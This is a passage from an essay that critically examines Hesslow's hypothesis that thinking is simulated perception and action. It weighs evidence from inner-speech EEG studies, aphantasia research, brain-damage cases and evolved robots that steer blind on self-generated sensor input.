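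However, the result supports a more general idea than Hesslow's. A sense of direction is not the same as seeing or hearing, and the head direction cells in this experiment are not in sensory cortex. The commands came from the midbrain, whereas Hesslow's simulated actions begin in the frontal lobes. Senzai and Scanziani do not know how the signal gets from the midbrain to the head direction cells, since no fibres connect them directly. It may pass through the brainstem or the cortex. Researchers could test Hesslow's claim more closely by recording from V1 at the same time, to see whether its activity changes as it would if the scene moved past during a real turn.

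The experiment also does not show that the mice had learned the connection. A given turn of the head always changes an animal's direction by the same amount, so the connection could be present from birth. But anticipation has to include things an animal can only discover, such as what is inside a particular fridge.

Senzai and Scanziani explain their results by saying that the sleeping brain uses its "internal model of the world" to simulate interactions with it. Hesslow would avoid the term "internal model", but his description of thinking as simulated interaction is very similar. A more important question is whether the same thing happens in awake animals. Senzai and Scanziani point out that during REM sleep, the brain must ignore any signal that the head has not turned, or it would keep correcting its sense of direction. An awake rat deciding which way to go at a junction still receives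 signals from its eyes and inner ears, and these might correct a simulated turn before it had any effect.

In human dreams, the image may sometimes come before the action. *fMRI Evidence for Default Mode Network Deactivation Associated with Rapid Eye Movements* argues that the eye movements of REM sleep are like those we make when looking around while awake, and that sleepers make them automatically to explore what they see in the dream. Hesslow's chain allows for this order, because a simulated perception can lead to a simulated action as well as follow from one. But an eye movement that responds to a dream image does not explain where that image came from.

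### Saying a syllable silently

Inner speech is useful for testing whether an unexecuted action affects auditory cortex, because people can prepare a word at an agreed time without saying it. Xing Tian and David Poeppel had argued that imagining speech involves an efference copy, but earlier recordings of brain activity during inner speech were hard to interpret. In 2014, *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* argued that these recordings did not support the usual view that the brain predicts the sound of inner speech in the same way as the sound of speaking aloud.

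Whitford, Jack and colleagues developed a better test in *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech* (2017). People watched a line move across a screen towards a marker. The moment it reached the marker, they said a syllable in their heads and heard a syllable through headphones. In the version the team has used since, the silent syllable is "ba" or "bi", and the one in the headphones matches it half the time. In a third condition, people only listen.

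The researchers measured the N1, an electrical wave from auditory cortex that appears on the scalp about a tenth of a second after a sound. When people speak aloud, their own voice produces a smaller N1 than the same sound from a loudspeaker. If inner speech sends a similar prediction to auditory cortex, a matching syllable in the headphones should also produce a smaller N1.

It did, and the team later repeated the result in *Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram Distinguish the Content of Inner Speech*. There, the N1 was 0.64 microvolts smaller when the syllables matched than when people only listened, and 0.39 microvolts smaller than when the syllables differed. These differences are small for a wave of roughly 5 microvolts, but the comparison between "ba" and "bi" is important because people were producing inner speech at the same moment in both cases. If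 that effort had simply distracted them from the sound, the N1 should have shrunk whichever syllable they heard.

Patel suggested that the effect might have nothing to do with inner speech. People learned which syllable to say before each block of trials, and this might have led them to expect to hear it, even though it was no more likely than the other one. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, tested this by showing 70 people a syllable and asking them to remember it without saying it in their heads. The N1 was no smaller when they then heard that syllable. It was slightly larger than when they had remembered "fo", which they never heard, but this difference may have been due to chance.

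This is good evidence against Patel's explanation, although it depends on comparing different people in different experiments. Some of the 70 may have repeated the syllable to themselves anyway, but probably not exactly when the sound came, and the team's earlier work suggests the timing has to be precise.

However, the experiments do not separate imagining saying a syllable from imagining hearing it. People who say "ba" in their heads usually seem to hear it too. If they can bring that sound to mind without preparing to speak, the imagined sound alone might shrink the N1. The effect shows that inner speech changes how auditory cortex responds to a matching sound, but not that the change starts in the motor system.

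### Why movement makes some sensations weaker

The reduced N1 is also a problem for Hesslow, because his theory requires an unexecuted action to increase activity in sensory cortex, but here the response to a sound became smaller. Many real movements have the same effect. Hesslow cites evidence that cortex responds less to touch when people tickle themselves, which probably helps explain why tickling yourself is so hard. David Schneider and colleagues reported in 2014 and 2018 that movement also suppresses responses in the auditory cortex of mice.

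The suppression can be quite specific. In *Error-dependent modulation of speech-induced auditory suppression for pitch-shifted voice feedback*, 22 people heard their own voices while they made sounds. Their brains' response was most suppressed when they heard their normal voice, and the suppression was weaker or absent when the researchers changed its pitch. The brain must therefore already have some information about how the voice should sound, or it could not treat the changed voice differently. Hesslow can cite this as evidence for anticipation, but it does not show that the brain stores this information as activity like that of hearing.

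Hesslow replies that the suppression comes after the movement is complete, while the simulated perception comes earlier. On this view, someone about to say a word has activity in auditory cortex like that of hearing it, and then responds less to the word itself.

This claim cannot be quite right as Hesslow states it. People hear their voices while they are still speaking, and in Whitford and colleagues' experiments on inner speech, suppression occurred without any completed movement. But Hesslow could say instead that suppression affects real sounds when they arrive, and that simulated perception comes before those sounds. The inner speech experiments don't rule this out.

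The smaller responses might support Hesslow's hypothesis. Suppose a real "ba" normally raises activity in a group of cells from 0 to 10 units. If saying "ba" silently has already raised it to 4, the real sound can add only 6, and the smaller response is a sign of simulated perception. But the brain might instead subtract an expected 4 units from the incoming 10, which would also leave 6. If so, silent speech with no sound in the headphones would not produce activity like that of hearing, and might reduce activity instead.

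Brain activity before the sound arrives, or when it never does, can help tell these explanations apart. Whitford and colleagues describe earlier work by Chung and others that found a slow change in the EEG in the half second before the sound. The same change appeared when people were only waiting to listen, so it seems to reflect preparation for an event rather than the sound of a particular syllable. The reversed signals in musicians who imagined Bach melodies fit subtraction better, but a small group of cells might still simulate sounds without producing a signal detectable at the scalp.

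In the recordings from mouse V1, some of the frontal fibres became active well before the mice started to run, so a signal reaches visual cortex early enough to count as anticipation. The V1 cells showed less of this early activity. On average they became active 0.43 seconds after the run began, compared with 0.28 seconds for the fibres. By then the pattern on the screen was already moving. Hesslow's reply therefore fits the timing of some of the incoming signals better than that of the average V1 cell.

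Actions may excite some sensory cells and suppress others. Running makes many cells in mouse V1 more active even in the dark, while the same kind of movement reduces responses to sound in auditory cortex. A theory in which every action switches on the perception that usually follows it is too simple to explain this. Hesslow needs to say which cells an unexecuted action excites, and why the others become less responsive.

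### Images that start without an action

Some images do not seem to need an action. In a 2000 study by Nyberg and colleagues, people saw words paired with sounds. Later, the words alone activated their auditory cortex. Hesslow cites this as evidence that one perception can set off another directly.

These direct links could explain much of imagery. The people in Kraemer's study who heard a gap in a familiar song may have continued it because each note reminded them of the next. They could also have been preparing to hum, but nothing in the study suggests that this was necessary. The hallucinations of Charles Bonnet syndrome seem to start in visual cortex, without involving the frontal lobes. When someone asks us to imagine a teacup, the word alone may bring back the sight of one.

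Hesslow could again appeal to abstract actions, such as looking at the cup or listening to the song, but then almost any image could count as the result of one. A more useful question is whether preparing a particular action changes what people imagine. If someone looks at a cup of coffee and prepares first to lift it and then to knock it over, the activity in their visual cortex should change even though the cup stays the same.

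Planning depends on differences of this kind. Tolman's rats had found a dark box after some visits to the maze junction and a light box after others. If the sight of the junction only reminded them of what had followed it, they might have thought of both boxes and become afraid without knowing which way to turn. Preparing to turn left would bring only the dark box to mind. Seeing the left arm might also do this, even if the rat wasn't preparing to walk down it, but the rat would first have to look left.

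## Can people think without simulated perception?

Suppose that when one of Tolman's rats prepared to turn left, its visual cortex became active as if it had seen the dark box. The rat might still have turned right without this activity, if abstract knowledge of the danger was enough to stop it from going left. Recordings cannot show whether the rat needed the activity, because they could look the same either way. Researchers need to know what happens to thinking when simulated perception is missing.

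If planning a journey requires simulated perception, nobody who lacks it should be able to plan one. A stroke that takes away both abilities supports this claim only weakly, since one stroke can damage two unrelated things. Someone who lacks simulated perception and still plans well is stronger evidence against it, but we would have to know that the simulated perception is absent and not just unnoticed. We would also have to know how they plan. They may use a different method, as many blind people use a cane to find their way, and then their success wouldn't show that other people plan without simulated perception.

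### Losing images after brain damage

In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti described patients with unilateral neglect, who fail to notice things on one side after damage to the opposite parietal lobe. They asked the patients to imagine standing on one side of a familiar square and describe it from memory. The patients described only the buildings on their right. When they imagined standing on the opposite side, they could describe buildings they had just left out, because these were now on the right.

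So the patients had not forgotten the missing buildings. Their recall depended on where they imagined standing, which is easier to explain if recalling a square is like looking at it than if it is like reading a list. Hesslow cited these patients in 2002 as evidence for simulated perception. However, neglect is mainly a problem with attention. The patients may have been unable to simulate the act of looking left. That would also fit Hesslow's hypothesis, but it would not show that recalling a place requires activity in visual cortex.

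Hesslow also claimed in 2002 that many people with damage to visual cortex lose their mental images. The effect depends on where the damage is. People can keep vivid images after losing early visual cortex, but they often lose them after damage to the left temporal lobe. *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases that its co-author Paolo Bartolomeo and others have collected. Extensive damage to the left temporal lobe can impair every kind of imagery, while smaller injuries there can affect only one kind, such as faces or colours. Hesslow's claim therefore holds much better for the fusiform gyrus and neighbouring areas than for V1.

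*The Architect Who Lost the Ability to Imagine* supports this. The researchers compared an architect who had lost visual imagery with patients who had similar problems in thinking and perceiving but could still imagine things. Only the architect had damage to the left fusiform gyrus and to the right lingual gyrus, another part of visual cortex.

Most of these cases are evidence about what imagery needs, not what thought needs. Liu and colleagues describe an exception, a man known as VSB. After a stroke in the left temporal lobe, he had trouble recognising letters and did badly on questions about their shapes, but he could answer them when he was allowed to mimic writing the letters. He seems to have done badly because he had lost the image, as Hesslow would expect, and movement gave him another way to find the answers. It would be useful to know whether preparing to write a letter without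 moving his hand would also have helped.

Damage outside sensory cortex can also affect imagination. Hesslow cites a 2007 study by Demis Hassabis and colleagues, which found that people with hippocampal amnesia struggle to imagine new experiences. This suggests that sensory and motor areas cannot build a new scene by themselves. Hesslow could say that the hippocampus helps retrieve learned links, while a supporter of Tolman could say that it contains the cognitive map. People with this kind of amnesia can usually still hold a conversation and reason about what is in front of them, so thought does not depend on building new scenes. But their sensory cortex may still produce simpler simulated perceptions, so studying them doesn't clearly test whether people can think without simulated perception.

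### Measuring the absence of images

People with aphantasia may offer a better test, because most have had it all their lives and have no brain injury that could affect other abilities. According to *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026), about 3–5% of people have aphantasia. Most of them report faint images, and perhaps 0.7% of the population report none.

The usual measure is the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire. It asks people to imagine four scenes, such as a sunrise and a familiar shop, and to rate 16 details from 1 ("no image at all") to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). Totals run from 16 to 80. Nobody can compare their images with anyone else's, so two people with equally clear images might give them different ratings. However, Monzel and colleagues think that people with no images at all can reliably tell that they have none.

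Researchers therefore add tests that depend less on self-description. In one test, which uses binocular rivalry, imagining one of the two competing patterns beforehand usually makes people more likely to see that pattern. This effect is weaker or absent in people without imagery. However, the test does not separate vivid imagers from average ones. When researchers leave out people with no imagery, the link between vividness ratings and the strength of the effect disappears.

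Another test measures the pupils, which people cannot control at will. Most people's pupils shrink when they imagine a bright light, but *Mind blindness decoded* (Matson, 2025) reports that this response is missing in people with aphantasia. These tests make it unlikely that they have ordinary mental images and merely describe them differently.

### What people with aphantasia can do

People with aphantasia can usually say whether a strawberry or a cherry is the darker red. Liu and colleagues tested this kind of knowledge in ten people who had never had visual images and ten with average or vivid imagery. The volunteers heard the names of two things, then had eight seconds to picture the second one before hearing the question. They had to say, for example, whether a beaver or a fox is longer, which of two celebrities has the rounder face, or which of two French cities lies to the left of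 Paris.

The people with aphantasia were about as accurate as the other group. They took 0.21 seconds longer on average, but they were also 0.43 seconds slower when they could see pictures of the things in question, so the delay was not specific to imagining. The groups were equally fast on questions about abstract words. Eight of the ten people with aphantasia said they tend to break a picture into parts and label them, and that they recall the list of labels when asked to visualise it. This is close to the abstract format that Pylyshyn proposed, although people's descriptions of how they think may be wrong.

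People with aphantasia can also do mental rotation. But Monzel and colleagues point out that people can solve these problems in several ways, such as describing the shapes in words, comparing particular features, or imagining a movement. Someone who imagines turning the object by hand without picturing it is still simulating an action, and might even simulate how the turn would feel. That explanation will not work for everyone, since most people with aphantasia report weak or absent imagery in several senses, and only about 10% lack visual imagery alone.

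People with aphantasia also have fairly good visual memory. Monzel and colleagues cite studies that found small differences in working memory and others that found none. In face recognition, people with aphantasia did worse only when the pictures were poor, for example because of visual noise. Monzel and colleagues suggest that other strategies, such as describing things in words, fail only on the hardest tasks. If so, easy memory tests will make imagery look less useful than it is.

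The clearest difficulties for people with aphantasia are in remembering their own lives. *Behavioral and Neural Signatures of Visual Imagery Vividness Extremes* (2021) found that they did as well as others on standard memory tests, but worse when they had to recall personal events or imagine scenes. *Hippocampal-occipital connectivity reflects autobiographical memory deficits in aphantasia* (2024) reports that they recalled personal events with fewer visual details, less confidence and less emotion.

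According to *Missing images*, a 2025 review, people without mental images give fewer details about times, places and emotions when they describe their memories. They also give fewer visual details, as we might expect, since they have fewer to describe. Their memories are no less accurate, however. The review compares this pattern to that of people with hippocampal damage, but stresses that the two groups differ greatly. The loss of detail fits well with Hesslow's account of long-term memory, in which we recall a place by simulating a visit to it. But a weak connection between the hippocampus and visual cortex might cause both the less detailed memories and the missing images.

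Planning matters more to Hesslow, but the evidence about it is less direct. In *A cognitive profile of multi-sensory imagery, memory and dreaming in aphantasia*, Dawes, Keogh and colleagues (2020) found that people with aphantasia reported imagining the future less vividly and in less detail. That need not make their plans worse, since someone who cannot picture next week's hotel can still book it, check the trains and pack a coat. The Tower of London puzzle would be a better test, because it has right answers and Hesslow explains how people solve it move by move. Monzel and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia may have an advantage on some complex reasoning problems, because irrelevant sensory details do not distract them.

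### When an image causes fear

Emotion provides some of the best evidence that simulated perception has effects of its own. In Hesslow's account, the simulated sight of the dark box has to frighten the rat, while under the by-product argument, knowing about the danger could be enough. Researchers can test this in people with aphantasia, who can understand a frightening story without picturing it.

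In a 2021 study that Monzel and colleagues describe, Wicken and colleagues measured how much people sweated by the electrical conductance of their skin. Frightening pictures had a similar effect on people with and without mental imagery, but frightening descriptions had a weaker effect on people without it. Their normal response to the pictures suggests that they were not just calmer in general. Monzel and colleagues later found the same difference with stories meant to arouse sympathy.

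*The heart's eye* (2025) reports something similar for pleasant emotions. When people with vivid imagery imagined a loved one or an intimate scene, their hearts sped up and their visual areas became active. In people with aphantasia, heart rate barely changed and visual areas showed little or no activity. The study compared people at the two extremes of imagery vividness, who may also differ in other ways, including how they process emotions and signals from their own bodies.

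These results are evidence that mental images can contribute to fear. If knowing what a story says were enough to produce the usual fear, people with aphantasia should have responded to the words as strongly as everyone else. But the results do not show that fear at a distance requires simulated perception, because most people with aphantasia presumably still avoid things they know to be dangerous. Similarly, a rat that lacked mental imagery might feel less fear at the junction and still turn right.

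### Visual cortex without visual images

The Paris Brain Institute, where several of Liu's colleagues work, has stated that research on aphantasia shows people can reason, imagine and create without mental imagery. That conclusion is reasonable if "mental imagery" means images that people experience. But Hesslow's hypothesis concerns activity in sensory cortex, which might continue in people who experience no images.

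Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, looked for such activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Matson reports that they scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 with typical imagery while the participants looked at coloured stripes or tried to imagine them. A classifier could identify from V1 activity which pattern people were trying to imagine, equally well in both groups, even though those with aphantasia reported little or no image.

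However, this information was not in the same form as during seeing. A classifier trained on brain activity during seeing could also identify what people imagined if they had typical imagery, but not if they had aphantasia. Each side of V1 normally deals with the opposite half of the scene, but in aphantasia the activity that distinguished the patterns was on the same side as the imagined pattern. The aphantasia group also responded less strongly to real stripes, so their visual cortex may work somewhat differently even when they look at things.

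Joel Pearson, one of Chang's co-authors, told Matson that it is as if the brain in aphantasia did the calculation but never displayed the answer. People who cannot picture the stripes may also do something else, such as turning their eyes or attention in a particular direction, and the classifier may have picked up on that instead. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* lists the small sample and the lack of eye tracking among the study's limitations.

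Liu and colleagues used a more powerful 7-tesla scanner, which let them examine small brain areas in each person separately. When people with aphantasia tried to imagine faces, colours, words or places, they activated much the same specialised areas of the temporal lobe as other people. Their left fusiform region was also just as active. In both groups, activity in the central part of V1 fell below its resting level during imagery, and it fell further in people with aphantasia.

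People with aphantasia also had more activity in a network on the right side of the brain that helps to redirect attention. In their left fusiform region, the pattern of activity during imagining was less similar to the pattern during seeing, and this region worked less closely with frontal and parietal areas. Liu and colleagues suggest that activity in the temporal lobe may be enough to give people access to visual information, such as the shape of a beaver, but that they experience it as an image only when frontal and parietal areas are also involved. This explanation is promising but not established, as there were only ten people in each group. *Congenital aphantasia reveals frontotemporal and cingulate structural alterations* provides some support, since it found structural differences in frontal and temporal areas in 18 people with aphantasia.

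The two studies disagree about V1. Chang and colleagues could decode what people imagined from activity there, but Liu and colleagues found no clear information about what either group imagined. The tasks may explain this, because V1 is well suited to representing stripes but not the length of a beaver. More importantly, both studies found that imagining is less like seeing in people with aphantasia than in people with typical imagery.

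Other results suggest that activity in early visual cortex could still be useful to people with aphantasia. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024) reports that researchers could reconstruct remembered images equally well from brain activity in strong and weak imagers. In both groups, the quality of the reconstructions was closely related to how precisely people remembered the images. We would expect this if the activity helps people remember, but precise memories stored elsewhere might also produce a clearer signal in visual cortex.

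Sounds can also affect visual cortex, which is relevant to Hesslow's idea that one perception can set off another. In most people, early visual cortex contains some information about the sounds they are hearing. *Decoding sound content in the early visual cortex of aphantasic participants* found less of this information in 23 people with aphantasia. *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* (2024) concludes that information in V1 does not guarantee an image. So a sound may set off some visual activity in people with aphantasia without making them see anything.

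### Unconscious images, or none?

The philosopher Bence Nanay thinks that some people with aphantasia have mental images without being conscious of them. In *Unconscious mental imagery*, he argues that researchers should stop treating imagery as conscious by definition, since many famous imagery experiments never took people's experience into account. He defines imagery as perceptual processing that the senses did not directly trigger, whether or not anyone experiences it. On this view, someone with aphantasia could solve a rotation problem using an image they never become aware of.

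In *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia*, Blomkvist argues that Chang and colleagues' results are a problem for Nanay. If an unconscious image of red stripes helps someone solve a task, it should carry the same information as the sight of red stripes, in the same format. A classifier trained on seeing should then recognise it. The classifier's failure suggests that either the information or the format is different. It is hard to see how different information could help with the task, and it is not clear why we should call activity in a different format an image. But Blomkvist adds that one study is not enough to refute a theory.

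In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) go further and argue that the activity Chang and colleagues found is not imagery, because it lacks the usual resemblance to perception. They say the same about the activity in Liu and colleagues' own scans. In *Mental imagery through the lens of aphantasia*, Scholz (2025) also reviews the evidence and rejects Nanay's proposal. But in *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, Horikawa (2025) reports at a conference that visual features shared with perception can be decoded in people with aphantasia. If larger studies confirm this, the classifier's failure in V1 may have more to do with stripes and V1 than with aphantasia in general.

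On Nanay's reading, Hesslow's account of thinking would still hold. The account requires a simulated perception to lead to the next simulated action, but none of its three assumptions requires the person to notice that perception. People with aphantasia could therefore plan and mentally rotate objects in the same way as everyone else.

Hesslow wrote in 2012 that an inner world is "an unavoidable consequence of the simulation process". If some people simulate seeing all day without experiencing any images, simulation doesn't always produce an inner world, and Hesslow has to explain what turns simulation into experience. He could adopt Liu and colleagues' suggestion that frontal and parietal areas must also be involved. But this would add a fourth assumption to his account, and simulation alone would no longer explain the inner world.

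If Scholz and colleagues are right, people who do not simulate seeing have no visual images, as Hesslow's account of the inner world predicts. But the same people can remember gratings, compare the shapes of animals and mentally rotate objects, so they would be doing these tasks without the simulation that Hesslow says makes them possible.

Hesslow could try to avoid both problems by saying that the activity in aphantasia is similar enough to perception to guide thinking, but not enough to produce an image. This may be true, since activity could have some of the right effects without forming the pattern that a classifier detects. But he would need to say in advance how similar the activity must be to guide thinking and how similar it must be to produce an image, because otherwise he could explain any result by moving the two thresholds.

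The philosopher Ian Phillips offers a different explanation. His *Aphantasia reimagined* (2025) compares aphantasia to agnosia, a group of conditions in which people lose some ways of recognising things and keep others. His *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia* argues that people with aphantasia often cannot imagine how objects look but can still imagine where things are. This would explain why they do well at mental rotation but struggle to recall what a childhood kitchen looked like. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two groups differed greatly on a questionnaire about picturing objects but hardly at all on one about spatial thinking.

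Liu and colleagues doubt that this questionnaire measures spatial imagery. Many of its questions are about abilities such as geometry, and people can answer them without imagining anything. When people with aphantasia had to imagine a map of France, they placed the cities correctly but reported almost no image, and their fusiform region was as poorly connected as in the other tasks. Phillips could reply that spatial imagery need not feel like seeing a map. But spatial imagery of that kind begins to resemble Grush's amodal model, which tracks where things are without producing an image. If spared spatial imagery explains how people with aphantasia think, it may support Grush's model at least as much as Hesslow's hypothesis.

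### Thinking without an inner voice

Some people also say they have little or no inner voice. On Hesslow's account, silent speech means preparing words and hearing them, so these people might be unable to think in words, or might do so without noticing the sound.

To test this, researchers need a task that people cannot do without the sound of a word. Judging whether two words rhyme is a common choice, but *Inner Speech*, a review of the field, notes that people can sometimes tell from the spelling. Using pictures instead of written words makes it harder to rely on spelling. Someone shown a bear and a chair has to find both words and compare how they sound to decide whether they rhyme.

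*Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* gave a task of this kind to people whose language was impaired by brain damage. They were right only 54% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. When the experimenter spoke the words aloud, they were right 87% of the time, though these words were more common, which may have helped a little. The low score was therefore not due to a general inability to judge rhymes, and the researchers found that trouble naming objects did not explain the difference either. Most likely, these people could not reliably produce the sounds in their heads.

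This shows, unsurprisingly, that simulated hearing helps with questions about sound. It matters more whether people without an inner voice also reason badly about things other than words. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* found that people with aphasia often do. But reasoning was also greatly impaired in those who could repeat words quite well and had trouble understanding them. If we reasoned mainly by hearing words in our heads, being able to repeat them should have protected these people's reasoning more than it did. Understanding seems to matter more than sound, as Mahon and Caramazza would expect. Brain damage can also impair reasoning directly, though, so people who have never had an inner voice would be a better test.

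### Which kinds of thinking?

In 2002 Hesslow wrote that thinking consists of simulated interaction with the environment. By 2012 he had added "or at least some very important kinds of thinking". The evidence from aphantasia justifies the change, because someone who has never had a visual image can still tell you that a cherry is darker than a strawberry. Hesslow would have to rely on unconscious simulation to maintain that all such thinking involves simulated perception, but most brain scans so far suggest that the brain activity in aphantasia is not much like that in perception.

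The evidence supports the weaker claim that simulated perception helps with some kinds of thinking better than the claim that they are impossible without it. People with aphantasia, who lack mental images, recall their own past in less detail, imagine scenes less well, and respond less strongly to frightening stories, but they still do all three to some degree. These are important parts of mental life, and simulated perception probably contributes to them in most people.

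Hesslow's wording also makes the softer claim very hard to refute. If people with aphantasia turn out to be excellent at some task, he can say that it isn't one of the important kinds. The claim becomes testable if we hold him to his own examples, such as the Tower of London, mental rotation and working memory. Someone might solve the Tower of London as quickly as other people, and make the same sort of mistakes, while their sensory cortex shows nothing that resembles seeing or feeling the balls move. Hesslow's explanation of the puzzle would then be wrong for that person.

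Hesslow could still say that most people solve the task by simulation and that a person with aphantasia has found another way. That would be a claim about what ordinary brains usually do, so evidence from people with aphantasia could not refute it. To test it, researchers would have to disrupt visual cortex in people with typical imagery while they plan their moves, and see whether they plan any worse.

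## Robots that steer by self-generated input, and what an inner world is

Planning by simulation is easier to test in robots than in people. A robot's builders know every connection in its control system, and they can disconnect the sensors and feed the system its own predictions. To test it in people, researchers would have to disrupt a brain they only partly understand.

Hesslow took part in experiments of this kind. He claims that simple associations between actions and their results are enough for simulation, and that simulation inevitably leads to an inner world, meaning experience that does not immediately depend on external input. Experiments can test the first claim, but the second is harder to test because the robots cannot report what they experience, if they experience anything.

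### Predictions that missed the corners

Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001), in *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, used a computer simulation of the Khepera, a round robot about 55 millimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors could detect a wall only from about one robot's width away, and a small neural network turned their readings into wheel speeds.

The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to produce the network, rather than programming it or teaching it to drive. The algorithm tested 150 networks, copied the best 30 with random changes, and repeated this for 500 generations. Within 100 generations it produced networks that could drive around a small maze without hitting the walls. In a second experiment, the networks also had to predict the next sensor readings. The algorithm picked the 60 best drivers in each generation and then kept the 30 best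 predictors among them.

Finally, the researchers took good predictors and cut off their sensors for ten steps at a time, using each prediction as the next reading. The robots steered badly. The two the paper describes in detail hit a wall only once, but often failed to start a turn when they needed to.

In *Internal simulation of perception* (2005), Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow later traced the problem to the front sensors. In a corridor, the side sensors are active most of the time, while the front ones detect almost nothing until just before a corner. If the front readings change in 5 steps out of 100, a network that always predicts "no change" is right 95 times, so predicting the other five correctly brings little extra reward. But the robot has to turn in those five steps. One robot that followed the wall on its right always predicted full activation of a right-hand sensor, and was usually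 correct.

Jirenhed and colleagues concluded that the result was evidence neither for nor against the simulation hypothesis. That seems fair, since the network was tiny and the sensors had a very short range. In 2012, Hesslow still cited both this study and the 2005 one as showing that anticipation can enable robots to navigate, though only the 2005 study shows this.

### Rewarding good driving instead of good predictions

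For the 2005 experiments, Ziemke and colleagues gave the simulated robot a sensor that could detect upright rods up to about 30 centimetres away, so its readings changed gradually as the robot approached one. The new maze was a circuit of four equally long corridors, with a rod beyond the end of each. The sensor detected the rods over the walls, so the robot had to avoid walls it could not detect.

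Two separate networks controlled the robot. The sensorimotor module turned ten sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels. The prediction module took the sensor readings and the wheel speeds and produced ten numbers to use as the next readings. Together they formed a simple version of Hesslow's chain.

The researchers evolved the sensorimotor module first, with the sensor working. At each step it scored:

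score = left speed + right speed − difference between the two speeds

A wheel speed of 1 means full speed forwards, 0.5 means standing still and 0 means full speed backwards. Driving straight at full speed scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Turning with one wheel stopped scores 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and spinning on the spot scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A crash ended the run, so the best strategy was to drive fast and straight and turn only at the corners.

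The researchers then evolved the prediction module with the sensor switched off, using the same scoring rule. That rule did not reward accurate predictions, so the module could output any ten numbers as long as the sensorimotor module responded to them by driving well.

This worked much better. In the example the paper analyses, the robot drove one lap of the circuit with its sensor on and a second lap blind. The blind lap lasted more than 100 steps, included four well-timed turns, and followed almost the same path as the first. Some robots drove blind for hundreds of steps.

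Many other blind runs eventually ended in a collision. Some of the mistakes were small. One robot turned too early at the first corner and would have hit the wall, but when the researchers removed the walls, it traced the shape of the circuit almost perfectly at a slightly wrong angle. Other failures were more basic. No prediction module learned to support the sensorimotor modules that drove straight at the rod and then turned sharply. Evolving the two modules together didn't help, although the researchers had expected this to make the behaviour easier to predict.

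### Counting steps without a counter

The numbers that guided the robot on its blind round looked very little like real sensor readings. No prediction module in these experiments produced input that resembled real readings.

Completely accurate predictions would have left this robot stuck. While it turned a corner, it could detect no rod for several steps, so all ten readings stayed low. Neither module had any memory, and each always gave the same output for the same input. With the sensor on, this did not matter, because the next rod eventually came into view. With the sensor off, a correct prediction of ten low readings would make the sensorimotor module continue the turn. The prediction module would then predict ten low readings again, and the robot would turn forever.

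To leave the turn at the right moment, the robot needed input that changed at every step. For example, one of the ten numbers might rise from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the sensorimotor module might switch back to driving straight once that number passed 0.7. Ziemke and colleagues found such gradual changes in four of the ten inputs, which acted as a short-term memory of how many steps the robot had taken.

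The sensorimotor module also controlled the turns differently. When the sensor was on, one of its internal units mainly controlled the switch between driving straight and turning right. During the blind round, that unit stayed fully active and two others controlled the turns, which lasted four steps instead of five.

Hesslow's chain faces a similar problem wherever two moments look alike. Someone who imagines walking down a long, featureless corridor has much the same view at every step, so they cannot tell from the view when they have reached the end. But Hesslow thinks people can go on preparing an action for some time, so preparing to "walk to the end" might provide the memory that each imagined view lacks.

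### Is this simulated perception?

Ziemke and colleagues wrote that the self-generated input could perhaps not count as a simulation "in a narrow sense", because it was too unlike the real input. They suggested that the robot's equivalent of perception might instead be the activity of the sensorimotor module's internal units, which was somewhat more similar in the two rounds. But they noted that this similarity was inevitable, since the activity had to produce similar movements, and they asked whether it made sense to call the activity perception at all.

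I think their doubt is justified. Hesslow's hypothesis requires simulated perceptions to have the right effects, and these inputs had them. But a robot with two wheels can respond to its input in very few ways, so almost any signal that makes it turn at the right time will work. The experiment shows that self-generated input can replace real input in guiding a simple action, but not that the replacement has to resemble perception, the part of the hypothesis that the brain recordings are meant to support.

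A less serious objection is that the robot did not simulate its actions, because it really drove around the maze. But with its sensor off, its movements had no effect on the two modules until it crashed, so disconnecting the wheels would not have changed the chain of inputs and commands.

The word "associations" is a bigger problem, because Hesslow says that animals learn these links from experience, and no individual robot in these experiments learned anything. Each robot's connections came from thousands of generations of selection, and the prediction module's came from selection for driving blind. The experiments therefore support the claim that fairly simple connections are enough to run a chain of self-generated perceptions and actions. They are much weaker evidence about whether an animal could acquire such connections just by noticing what usually follows what.

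### People who walk with their eyes shut

The robot experiments were modelled on experiments with people that Lee and Thompson described in 1982. The participants looked around a room, paying attention to obstacles and marks on the floor. They then closed their eyes and walked to the marks, avoided the obstacles and threw objects at targets, almost as accurately as when they could see. Ziemke and colleagues suggest that the participants might have continued to "see" the room internally.

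But Lee and Thompson's volunteers might also have kept track of their position without seeing anything, like Grush's walker in the corridor with closed eyes. They could feel their legs moving, and their inner ears could detect turns. The blind robot had no such help. However, the volunteers needed only a look at the room before they could walk, dodge and throw in it, while the robot could do only one thing, in the one maze for which its network had evolved.

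Repeating these experiments with people who have aphantasia would be useful. If they walk to the marks just as accurately, the task does not require conscious images, although they could still be simulating unconsciously.

### Would any memory do?

If the self-generated input in the 2005 robot mainly served as a memory, a robot with some other kind of memory might not need it. Van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik tested this in *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour* with an even simpler simulated robot. It moved left and right along the bottom of a grid while objects fell diagonally towards it. It had four sensors and had to catch objects two squares wide and avoid those four squares wide.

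For the last few steps of each fall, the researchers cut off the sensors. Some robots had extra outputs that fed back into their inputs, so they could generate their own readings while blind. The researchers tried this with three types of network. Two had no memory of their own, and the third was recurrent, meaning some of its internal activity fed back into the network at the next step.

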